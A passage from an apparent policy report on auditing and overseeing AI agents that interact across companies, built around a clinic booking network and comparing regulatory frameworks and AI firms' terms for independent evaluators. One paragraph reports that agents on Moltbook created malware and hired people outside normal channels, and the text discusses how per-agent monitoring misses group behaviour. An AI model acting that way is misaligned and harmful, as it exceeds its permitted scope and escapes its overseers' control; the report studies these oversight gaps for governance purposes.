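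For now, Australia has introduced no new duty to report incidents involving AI agents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) examined the government's readiness in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), officials are to consider deadlines for reporting incidents involving agents, but the recommendations set no rule or start date.

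### What official frameworks require of interacting agents

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties. Its requirements for high-risk systems include keeping records, documenting the system, making human oversight possible and monitoring the system after release, but they don't apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the Act assigns these duties to roles such as provider, deployer, importer and distributor. These roles don't fit neatly when a task passes through several organisations' agents.

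If the clinic network's booking agents counted as high-risk, each company would presumably be the provider of its own agent and would have to document it. Nobody would be the provider of the network, because nobody built it as a product. Every company could document its agent fully and the network could still fail its audit under Rule 1. Jenkins and colleagues recommend working out how existing EU duties pass from one organisation to the next, including who must monitor, who can suspend approval and when a change requires a new certificate.

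Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, addresses agents more directly, with guidance for organisations that deploy them. This guidance fits best when a single owner runs all the agents, because each clinic and booking company could follow it without anyone taking responsibility for the result they produce together.

In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published a companion report that goes further, setting out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Three of them, traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility, correspond closely to the tools above, and another covers the stability of multi-agent systems. The clinics would still have to name an owner for each principle to turn it into a requirement. An auditor can easily check that someone can interrupt the agents when one company runs them all, but when several companies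 are involved, the auditor has to ask who may stop whose agent, and on what evidence.

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on the security of AI agents. The request imposes no requirements, but the replies show what a standard written for one agent could miss. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that monitoring each agent separately cannot detect behaviour that emerges from a group. Its example is Moltbook, where agents created a "religion" and new malware, and hired people outside normal channels.

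The argument is sound, since the holds at three clinics show the same thing on a small scale. Moltbook is a weaker example than it looks because, with so many agents per identified person, it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour emerged from the agents and how much their owners arranged.

Private standards have a similar limit. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions. It also discusses a trusted log for agents with different principals, but Reid and colleagues note that these principals are all within one organisation. They think the idea would extend to several organisations. Until a standard covers that case, the clinics' auditor can cite these frameworks for what each agent's owner should do, but will have to rely on the clinics' own agreement for the network.

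### How independent is the auditor?

Passing an audit means little if the clinics write the booking rule, choose the auditor, decide which logs the auditor sees and edit the report. Two AI companies have recently published terms for outside assessors that can be compared on three parts of independence: access, redaction and the right to publish.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information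 and ask them to delay publication. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

Anthropic's terms for METR seem stronger on publication, since an open-ended request for delay can make a finding useless by the time it appears. The scope of access may matter even more, because an assessor with an unlimited right to publish still can't report on systems it never saw. In both cases the company also grants the access, so it could presumably offer less next time to an assessor whose reports it disliked.

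Neither arrangement is designed for agents that interact across company boundaries. METR works with both companies, but separate access to each does not give it the right to combine their records. The customers who deploy the agents hold many of the logs needed to study these interactions.

The clinics' agreement could set stricter terms. The board that represents both groups of patients would appoint the auditor, and the clinics and booking companies would pay fixed shares of the cost in advance, whatever the verdict. Companies could redact patients' details and their agents' instructions, but they could not remove figures or verdicts, or hide the fact that they had redacted something. They could delay publication by up to 30 days, unless patients were at risk. The report would also list every record that the auditor requested but did not get, so any clinic that withheld its logs would be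 named.
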